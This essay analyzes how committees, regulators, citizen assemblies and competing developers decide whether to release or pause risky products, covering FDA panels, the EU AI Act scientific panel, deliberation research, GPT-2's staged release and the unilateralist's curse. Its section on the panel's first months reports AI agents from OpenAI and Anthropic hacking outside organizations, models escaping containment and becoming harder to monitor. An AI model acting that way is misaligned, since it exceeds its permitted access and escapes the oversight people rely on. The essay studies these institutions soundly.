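According to the US government's database of advisory committees, the FDA fully follows 84% of recommendations and partly follows another 10%. Estimates depend on what is counted. In a 2023 article in JAMA Health Forum, Daval, Kesselheim and colleagues looked at drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched 88% of 298 votes. The FDA approved new drugs after 97% of votes in favor but rejected them after only 67% of votes against. So when the FDA departed from a committee, it usually approved a drug that the committee had opposed.

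Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found the opposite in 2019. In their count for 2008 to 2015, which included medical devices, the FDA disagreed with 22% of its advisers' recommendations and was more restrictive than they were in three quarters of those cases. Together, the two counts give little reason to think the FDA is consistently more cautious or more permissive than its advisers.

Neither count shows who was right. High agreement could mean that both bodies judge well, or that both rely on the same trial and staff analysis. An approval after a negative vote isn't always a disagreement, because the company may have supplied better evidence since the vote. If the FDA rejects a drug that would have worked, patients never take it and the mistake stays hidden, so records like these reveal wrongful releases much more readily than wrongful pauses.

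### Aducanumab

The best-known recent departure concerned aducanumab, a Biogen drug for Alzheimer's that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two large trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. With more complete data, Biogen concluded that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. Many patients on the high dose also had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, mostly without symptoms.

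On 6 November 2020, eleven committee members voted on whether this was enough. They could answer yes, no or uncertain.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the successful trial, taken alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller, earlier trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the disease's biology? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
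| Considering everything, is it reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Within the FDA, the clinical reviewers found the successful trial persuasive, but the statistical reviewer did not. On 7 June 2021, the agency approved the drug through a different legal route, accelerated approval. This route allows a drug onto the market if it changes something measurable that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA relied on the drug's removal of amyloid. It had not asked the committee whether amyloid removal was a good enough predictor, and the closest question it had asked, the third, received no votes against.

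The FDA overruled the committee on whether to approve the drug but did not exactly contradict the committee's answers. Critics thought this made things worse, because the agency had changed the question after losing the vote. *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* (2023) describes the controversy that followed. Three committee members resigned within days, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later wrote a report about the committees with Joseph Daval, *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (2023).

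Other institutions then limited the drug's use. The EU's medicines regulator recommended against approving it in December 2021. In April 2022, Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, restricted coverage mainly to patients in clinical trials. A congressional investigation criticized how closely the FDA had worked with Biogen. Sales were tiny, and in January 2024 Biogen announced it would abandon the drug and stop the confirmatory trial.

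Aducanumab's commercial failure doesn't prove the committee right, because a drug can fail commercially and still work. The trial that might have settled whether it works ended early. Two later drugs that also remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials, and FDA committees supported both unanimously. These results make the agency's reliance on amyloid look more reasonable than it did in 2021. Even if aducanumab works, though, the committee could have been right that the two conflicting trials were weak evidence for it.

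Even a clear outcome in one case would reveal little about committees in general. Suppose we think committees are right either 85% or 60% of the time, and consider both equally likely. One correct verdict would raise the probability of the higher figure from 50% to only 59%. Seventeen correct verdicts out of 20 would raise it to 95%. The FDA's long record is therefore more useful than its most famous case, at least where later evidence shows who was right.

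### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. On 2 August 2026, the office gained powers to demand access to frontier models, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and follows procedures set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025).

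The regulation allows at most 60 members, and the Commission appointed 60 on 1 June 2026, for renewable two-year terms. It chose them from applicants to a public call, based on expertise in areas such as model testing, cybersecurity and risk assessment. At least four fifths must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. No country in this group may have more than three members, and each should have at least one if it has a qualified applicant. The members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and most work in universities.

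The panel's range of specialties probably reduces correlated errors more than its range of countries does, because a biosecurity researcher and a computer security researcher are likely to miss different things.

During their terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including relevant ones of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations. People who used to work for a developer can still join. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, both used to work at OpenAI. Such members know how a developer makes decisions, though they may also have kept some of its assumptions. The rule is stricter for anyone the Commission appoints to evaluate a particular model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to consider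 that person's contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months.

### What it takes to issue an alert

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a category with extra safety duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company.

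At least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree to the alert. With 60 members, this means 31 votes however many people take part, so an absent member in effect votes no. Suppose each member independently has a 70% chance of taking part, and each participant has a 60% chance of supporting an alert about a real danger. The alert would then pass only 8% of the time, compared with 92% if everyone took part.

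Under the regulation, only a third of the members, or 20 people, need to support a request that the Commission demand information from a company. If an alert needed only that many, it would pass 93% of the time even at the lower turnout. A false alert does limited harm because it only starts an assessment, so the earlier reasoning about the harm from each kind of error would favor a low quorum. The regulation's stated reason for requiring a majority is that an alert may have consequences for the company. A better argument is that members need only have reason to suspect a risk, and a higher quorum offsets that caution.

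The panel can set more detailed voting rules, including for a "silence procedure", in which a proposal usually passes unless someone objects by a deadline. If this procedure were allowed for alerts, absent members would no longer block them. But it would give a lot of influence to whoever wrote the proposal, because agreeing would be the easiest response.

Limited access to evidence could cause herding even if everyone votes at once. For a given task, the Commission can appoint one panel member as rapporteur, to lead the work, and two others as contributors. When the Commission obtains confidential information from a company at the panel's request, only these three may see it. If they then recommended an alert, the other 57 members would have to vote without seeing the main evidence. They would probably follow the three, or vote no because they could not check the claim, so the sixty votes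 might contain little more information than three.

### What the Commission can do with an alert

The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act or close the case. If it first asks for more information, the two weeks start only when that information arrives. The regulation sets no deadline for the panel. If a model's daily harm doubled every five days, that harm would grow about sevenfold during the two weeks alone.

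The Commission then has several options, and it can also use them without an alert:

- It can demand documents and information under Article 91, with fines for misleading answers.
- It can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through outside experts, who may be panel members. The July 2026 rules let it ask for as much access as the company's own employees have.
- Under Article 93, it can request that the company reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. If the company offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.
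- In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This requires a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

The panel can therefore start a process, but only the Commission can decide the outcome. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but doesn't require reasons for closing an alert. In the aducanumab case, anyone could compare the FDA's decision with the committee's votes. An overruled AI panel might find it harder to make its disagreement public, because its members must also keep company information confidential.

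### The panel's first months

The first test came in July 2026, when an AI agent from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By October, the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into outside organizations, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction*. Lawyers disagree about what the Act covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers a model that escapes while the company is still testing it. Maarten Herbosch, a member of the panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

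The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, more than ten weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It then contributed questions to the Commission's information requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

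At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding what its first projects should cover. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to that date mention no qualified alert. The AI Office was already investigating the incidents, so an alert might have added nothing, and the lack of one doesn't show that the panel judged them harmless. Helping to write the questions was arguably more useful, because it could bring in evidence the Office would otherwise have lacked. No one yet knows whether 31 members would agree on an alert, or how the Office would respond.

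### What carries over from drugs to AI

The EU panel should adopt simultaneous voting, since doing so is easy and removes one source of correlated errors. The aducanumab case also suggests that the Commission should decide exactly what to ask before the panel votes. If the Commission might restrict a model on any of several grounds, it should ask the panel about each, so that it cannot later rely on one the panel never considered.

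The FDA's high rate of agreement with its committees is much weaker evidence about AI panels. A drug committee usually sees randomized trials, which compare similar patients with and without the drug on outcomes that the company chose in advance. The drug stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. No comparable trial shows whether a frontier model will help someone carry out a cyberattack. The developer may also replace or update the model within months, so by the time a panel has learned how to judge it, the panel may be advising on a model with different abilities.

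Drug committees also review many similar cases, such as cancer drugs tested in the same kind of trial, which lets researchers estimate the committees' competence and lets members learn from earlier mistakes. An AI panel that votes on one or two alerts a year would need decades to build such a record, and by then its early votes would concern systems that no longer exist. It could learn faster by making many small predictions, such as whether a safeguard will withstand the next month of attacks, and recording each member's answer.

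The two systems also have opposite defaults. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a slow committee delays the drug's benefits but does not expose the public to its harms. Developers can release a general-purpose AI model in the EU without such approval, so people may already be using it when the panel meets. In that case, a slow panel prolongs any harm the model is doing. When a risk is urgent, the Commission would do better to order interim measures and have the panel review them afterwards than to wait for 31 votes.

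## Discussion before deciding: experiments and public assemblies on AI

Members of a drug committee discuss the evidence before they vote, and the EU's AI panel also meets to talk. Discussion spreads evidence, so members are more likely to be right, but it also leads them to make the same mistakes, so their votes cancel out fewer errors.

Whether discussion helps or hurts can depend on the size of the group. Suppose discussion raises everyone's competence from 0.6 to 0.7 but also creates an opinion leader, no better than the rest, whom each member copies half the time. In a group of five, discussion raises the majority's accuracy from 68% to 75%. In a group of fifty-one, it lowers the majority's accuracy from 93% to 70%, because independent voting was already cancelling most of the members' errors.

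### Seeing other people's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy. The students worked in groups of twelve, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Depending on the question, they saw the average of the group's previous answers, everyone's answers, or nothing. When they could see other answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's average hardly got closer to the truth.

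The psychologist Simon Farrell replied the same year that the individual students in this experiment had become more accurate. Both findings can be true, because for any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose three people guess 60, 80 and 130, and the true number is 100. Their average, 90, is off by 10. If all three switch to 90, each is closer to the truth, but the average is still off by 10. Someone who relies on the average is no better off, and may trust it more because everyone agrees.

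Discussion can also improve the average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people in groups of 40. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, where everyone saw the answers of the same number of others, a centralized network, where one person was connected to everybody, or a control group, where people saw no one else's answers. In decentralized networks, the average reliably became more accurate as people revised their estimates. In centralized networks, it was more likely to get worse, because the central person pulled everyone towards his or her own estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

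The decentralized groups improved because people with accurate estimates tended to revise them less. If two people correctly guess 100 and a third guesses 160, the average is 120. If only the third person moves, halfway to the average, the new average is about 113. This works only if people who are right have some sense that they are. On a new kind of AI risk, the reviewer who revises least may be no more accurate than the others.

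In the review *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Other researchers think it is only part of the explanation. In *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed four experiments with 4,002 people and found that the effect of centralization depends on what people believed at the start. For example, if most members of a group guess far too low, an influential member who guesses high can improve the average. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) extends this finding to ordinary conversation, which becomes centralized whenever some people have more influence than others, even if nobody planned it.

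The discouraging result from Zurich has not held up in general. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière tested 1,958 people in groups of 22 to 212, who answered alone and then again after discussion. On logical and mathematical problems, discussion made both individual and combined answers more accurate. On factual questions, it improved individual answers and either improved the combined answer or left it unchanged.

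But most of these experiments scored numerical estimates, while a release decision is a yes or a no. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2022), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, found that on yes-or-no questions, exchanging views mostly enlarges whichever majority already exists, so when most of a group starts out wrong, even more of its members usually end up wrong. The vote can get worse even when the average estimate improves. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the chance of a serious incident is below 10%, and the true chance is 9%. Five reviewers estimate it at 6, 7, 8, 15 and 39%, so three correctly vote for release. They then see the average, 15%, and revise their estimates to 10.5, 11, 11.5, 15 and 18%. The average has moved closer to the truth, from 15% to about 13%, but all five now vote against release.

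### Many small discussions

Holding many separate discussions can preserve the benefits of discussion without everyone making the same mistake. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tried this with a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. People first answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, on their own. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five, agreed on answers, and gave revised answers of their own. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

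The same arrangement does well in the example of the fifty-one voters. If they split into seventeen groups of three, each with its own opinion leader and one vote, the majority of groups is right 98% of the time. The figure is 93% if nobody talks and 70% if all the voters follow one leader.

When Navajas and colleagues asked groups how they had reached their answers, the most common reply was that they had "shared arguments and reasoned together", according to Delaware Public Media's *No Man Is an Island*. It also notes that their paper covers only two experiments, one of them small, both about trivia. Researchers have since found a similar benefit from discussion in other settings, including forecasts of future events. Still, a group guessing the height of a tower can reason from buildings its members have seen, while five people discussing an unfamiliar AI model may have nothing comparable.

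### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion can spread evidence only if people mention it. Stasser and Titus (1985) had 84 groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the facts. When every student had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that most of the best candidate's strengths were each known to only one student, though the group together still had all the information. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, and only 18% of the groups given one chose the best candidate.

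Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability m, and k people know it, the chance that it comes up is:

P(fact comes up) = 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If each of four members independently has a probability m = 0.3 of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to stick with the choice they favored before the discussion, even after hearing the facts they lacked.

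The finding has replicated well. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups and found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Whether people talked face to face or through computers made no clear difference. These experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect, since researchers arrange the facts so that what everyone knows points to the wrong answer, and nobody knows how often that happens in real decisions.

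A decision about releasing an AI model could be a hidden profile, though, where members must pool facts they hold separately to find the right answer. In the earlier example, reviewers should withhold a model only if it has both a dangerous ability and weak safeguards. A biologist may know only about the ability and a security researcher only about the safeguards, so each has reason to favor release until they compare notes. A chair could ask reviewers to write down every relevant fact before anyone states a preference, then read out the facts that appear on only one list. Choosing reviewers who disagree also helps. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that groups solved hidden profiles more often when members started with different preferences, even if none of them initially favored the right answer.

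AI might also help people prepare for group discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first talked through their views with a chatbot that asked questions without pushing them in any direction. Their groups scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of how well participants justified their arguments and respected opposing ones. The total shift in opinion was the same as in other groups, and the index doesn't measure whether anyone was right.

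### What the public has been asked about AI

Several organizations have held public deliberations on AI since 2025. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample of people, let them study and discuss the subject, and survey them again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, and its members write recommendations together.

In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the poll as a collaboration with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants read briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups online. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefings for balance and accuracy, and some also served as the experts.

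Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them for medical or financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses if the agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. In the statements Stanford published, executives from Cohere and Meta welcomed the exercise but did not name any product decision it would change.

Like the Buenos Aires experiment, the platform divides people into separate groups. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of opinion change in three earlier Stanford polls, explains that the organizers randomly assign people to rooms that deliberate in parallel, so a persuasive speaker can sway only one room at a time. It also notes that software moderates the rooms, which removes the influence of individual human moderators. But everyone reads the same briefing, and if it leaves out a danger, all the rooms are likely to miss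 it.

That same month, the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland made 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and human control. The center offered the proposals to policymakers as a "compass", so no authority had to adopt them. Chance can also affect the results of a group this small. If 60% of the population would support a proposal after deliberating, a random group of 40 would fail to produce a majority for it 13% of the time.

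Neither event asked whether a particular model should be released or paused. A Stanford poll in October 2025 came closest to an actual decision. It dealt with Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and healthcare. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado deliberated, while control groups of 273 and 67 did not. But TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reported in March 2026 that the agreement to change the law came from a policy working group that included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce.

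### A public decision about a pause

The best example of a public deciding whether to end a pause comes from nuclear power. In 2017, South Korea's government suspended construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a panel of citizens whether to resume it. The president had campaigned on scrapping them. The panel came from a random survey of about 20,000 people, and 471 members completed the process. They studied materials from both sides for about a month, then met for three days. In the final survey, 59.5% chose to resume construction, and the government did so. The process took about three months.

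Deliberation mostly helped the panel's undecided members choose a side, and they split roughly as the others had. At the start, only 37% of the panel supported resuming and 36% were undecided, but almost nobody was undecided at the end. Among members who chose a side, the share for resuming went from 57.0% at first to 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% after the three-day session. These figures appear in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which compares the real panel with AI agents based on its members' survey records. Helping undecided people choose is useful for legitimacy, but it doesn't show that the panel's answer was right.

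A government could consult AI agents in an afternoon, but in this test the agents did not reach the same decision as real citizens. The real panel voted to finish building the reactors. Two simulated panels started with 47% and 70% in favor of resuming construction. After three rounds of debate, support was 44% and 45%, so both would have scrapped the reactors.

### Changing minds and getting things right

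Deliberative polls often report that people changed their minds, and organizers tend to present this as progress. To show that people became more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), which covers Meta's 2023 forum about chatbots, at least separates knowledge gains from changes of opinion. It also compares the 1,545 participants with 1,108 people who did not deliberate. But someone can learn how chatbots work without getting better at judging whether a given one is dangerous.

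In another poll, about AI in public services, support for AI rose as participants learned more, according to a summary in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Participants may have feared things that don't happen, or the materials may have explained the benefits better than the risks, which are harder to imagine. A control group can show that deliberation caused the change, but not which explanation is right. To find out, organizers could ask participants, before and after they deliberate, for the same kind of checkable predictions that would suit the EU's panel.

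### Who should be in the room

Randomly chosen citizens can notice problems that a company's staff may miss. A nurse or a tenant may have seen an AI system fail in ways no laboratory test covers. Most citizens also have no shares in an AI company and no product to launch, so they are less likely to share the blind spots of people who do. An open invitation loses some of this advantage because it favors people who already care about the subject. California's online consultation on AI and work began this way in May 2026, inviting any resident to contribute. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* (2026) says that a smaller, representative group will follow later in the year.

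A separate argument for involving the public is legitimacy. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* warns that AI policy made without the people it affects will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang add that rival companies and countries need a witness they can all trust. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that evaluators engaged by the labs cannot fill this role because they apply the labs' own risk thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly independent of both labs and governments, though it would still need someone to tell it what the models can do.

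This dependence is the main weakness of broad participation. Citizens can question experts, but they can't easily notice what the experts left out. Sharing the evidence with hundreds of people may also be dangerous if it describes how to attack something. An assembly that gets only a summary is in the same position as the 57 members of the EU's panel who may not see a company's confidential documents.

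Organizers also influence the result by choosing the questions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the forum's guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Neither question gave people a good opportunity to say that companies should not release agents yet. This can happen without bad faith, since a company planning a product naturally wants to know how people would like it. But a forum cannot correct a wrongful release that it never discusses.

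Public assemblies also take time. Three months was tolerable for the reactors because construction had stopped and an unfinished reactor harms nobody. But if an AI system's daily harm doubled every five days, it would be more than 250,000 times as large after three months. Landemore herself writes, in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, that a worldwide in-person process would be the right choice given a few years, but that "we may not have that much time".

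### Rules set by the public in advance

Some people therefore suggest that the public should decide early and let a small body act fast. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would have assemblies set the limits of emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether officials kept to them, while specialists diagnose the incident. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes how a citizen jury in Brussels considered a similar problem, in which an imaginary AI system allocates electricity during a shortage and nobody has time to consult the public about which homes lose power.

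This division of labor is especially well suited to deciding how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful pause, because the public can make that value judgment while experts estimate the probability that a system is unsafe. If the public decides that a wrongful release is 20 times as bad, the small body can use the same threshold as the five reviewers earlier and pause any system with more than about a 5% chance of being unsafe. At 5 times as bad, the threshold would be about 17%. However, the public's number would depend on how organizers asked for it, and people might give different answers about a chatbot and a tool for designing viruses.

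Companies can apply rules from the public without much delay. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Tech Policy Press) recounts how Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 people draft principles for AI, and how Anthropic then trained an experimental model on them. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" to give the public a say in the documents that guide how models behave. But principles for a chatbot's replies are easier to apply than a rule about when to withdraw the chatbot, because a company can test thousands of replies before release but may face only one emergency.

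Rules written in advance can also fail to cover what happens. For example, lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Even a clear rule leaves room for judgment when a case falls close to the limit, as Anthropic's 1.97 did against a threshold of two.

The earlier model of delay can be used to estimate how many situations a rule's writers must foresee for the rule to help. In that model, an official deciding alone within a day is right 75% of the time, for an expected loss of 26 units. Suppose a rule makes the official right 90% of the time in situations its writers foresaw, but only 50% of the time in others. If they foresaw 80% of situations, the expected loss falls to 19 units. If they foresaw only half, it rises to 31. The rule reduces the expected loss only if they foresaw more than about five situations in eight.

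Letting the official set the rule aside when it clearly doesn't fit would lower these losses to 14 and 18.5, provided the official always recognizes those situations. An official who dislikes the rule could abuse this exception, for instance by reporting a 4% chance of danger when the threshold is 5%. The small body should therefore record its estimates and reasons when it decides, before anyone knows how the case turns out. An assembly could then check them without the time pressure of the emergency, and rewrite the rule if officials keep finding that it doesn't fit.

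## GPT-2 in 2019: when any one of several developers can release

A panel, an assembly or a regulator can stop a release only if everyone who could release the system complies. When several developers can build the same system, one developer's decision to withhold it does not bind the others, and the public gets the system as soon as any of them decides to release it. AI researchers argued about this in 2019 over GPT-2, a model that is tiny by 2026 standards.

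### How OpenAI held the model back

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening with plausible paragraphs, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version about a twelfth of that size but withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse.

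OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls the decision an experiment. OpenAI was not sure the decision was right, and it knew that some researchers could rebuild and publish the model. It hoped to limit how many organizations could do so at first and to give everyone else more time to discuss the risks.

Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, the day after the decision, that academics who worked on language had reacted largely negatively. Critics said the model was nothing special, or that OpenAI was after publicity.

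In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine months to November gave the company time to study each version before publishing a larger one. Researchers at four outside institutions also studied the risks, and OpenAI gave them early access to the larger versions.

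### The students who rebuilt it

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the full model. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimated that the project took him 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, with Google providing most of the computing power for free. He said he would publish his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking with other researchers, he decided not to publish it.

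Announcing the plan also led Leahy to discover that his copy was much weaker than the original. He had assumed the two were about equally good until OpenAI helped him test his. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports that he had mixed his training data with his test data, among other errors. He now thought his copy probably wrote worse text than the small version OpenAI had published in February. He still withheld it, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because publishing it would have undermined his argument for caution. The discussion changed his decision, but it probably didn't prevent much harm because the model was so weak.

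Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a full-size replication, soon after OpenAI's August release. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had again provided. The students had no earlier experience with language models, and their model did about as well as OpenAI's on most test datasets. They published it because they thought so many people could replicate GPT-2 that withholding it was pointless, and because they considered such models the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

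The first reason was weaker than it sounds, because a group that can release a model may choose not to. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size version. If every group assumes that another will publish anyway, the first to act on this assumption makes it true. The reason gets stronger as more groups gain the ability, because one of them will probably publish eventually. OpenAI came to accept the second reason, and said in November that it was publishing the full model partly to help people detect its output.

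Another benefit of the students' work was the public imitation of OpenAI's unpublished dataset that they built to train their model. By 2023, people were downloading their dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### What misuse OpenAI found

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it published the full model. Its staff had been watching public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. These people seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues warn that such monitoring can miss governments and skilled criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

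The outside researchers found that misuse was possible. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

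The full model may never have been dangerous enough to withhold, which would make OpenAI's delay a wrongful pause, or the delay may have worked by giving people time to prepare. The Brown replication slightly favors the first explanation, since a full-size model had already been public for about two months without any harm that OpenAI could see. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a later essay by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI during the release. Clark compares the problem to betting on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be wrong about when.

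### Why the most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes situations like this one, in which any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone. The action then happens too often because the most optimistic actor decides, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

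In their model, a system has a true value V, which is positive if releasing it does more good than harm. N developers each estimate V with an independent error, and each releases the system if its own estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, then:

P(at least one developer releases) = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each developer correctly withholds the system 84% of the time. But all five withhold it only 0.84⁵, or 42%, of the time, so at least one developer releases the harmful system 58% of the time. The table compares this with other rules.

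| Who must favor release | Harmful system (value −1) gets released | Beneficial system (value +1) gets released |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, deciding for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | almost 100% |
| At least three of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

These developers are all unselfish, and each is as likely to guess too low as too high. But the highest of five such estimates is on average 1.16 above the truth, enough to make a system worth −1 look slightly beneficial. Bidders at auctions have the same problem, called the winner's curse, because whoever most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay.

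Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. Majority rule follows the middle estimate, which tends to get closer to the truth as the group grows. When any one member can act alone, the outcome follows the highest estimate, which tends to get further from the truth as the group grows. A rule that requires everyone's approval follows the lowest estimate, so it blocks too much. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

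The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared the two extremes in 1986, for organizations that choose which projects to fund. In what they called a polyarchy, any unit can approve a project, even if another has rejected it. In a hierarchy, every unit must approve it. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does. Which does better depends on how many of the projects are good and how bad each kind of mistake is.

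For the five developers, if harmful and beneficial systems are equally common, majority rule has the lowest expected loss of the three collective rules unless one error is at least 18 times as bad as the other. Requiring all five to agree is better if a wrongful release is that much worse than a wrongful pause, and letting any one of them release is better if the reverse is true. But developers rarely get to choose the rule. Once several of them can build a system, any one of them can release it unless a law or an agreement prevents it.

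Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, although they usually make a group's decisions worse. If the correlation between any two developers' errors rises from 0 to 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five releases the harmful system falls from 58% to 41%, because their estimates are less spread out. Majority rule still does better, but its error rate rises from 3% to 11%.

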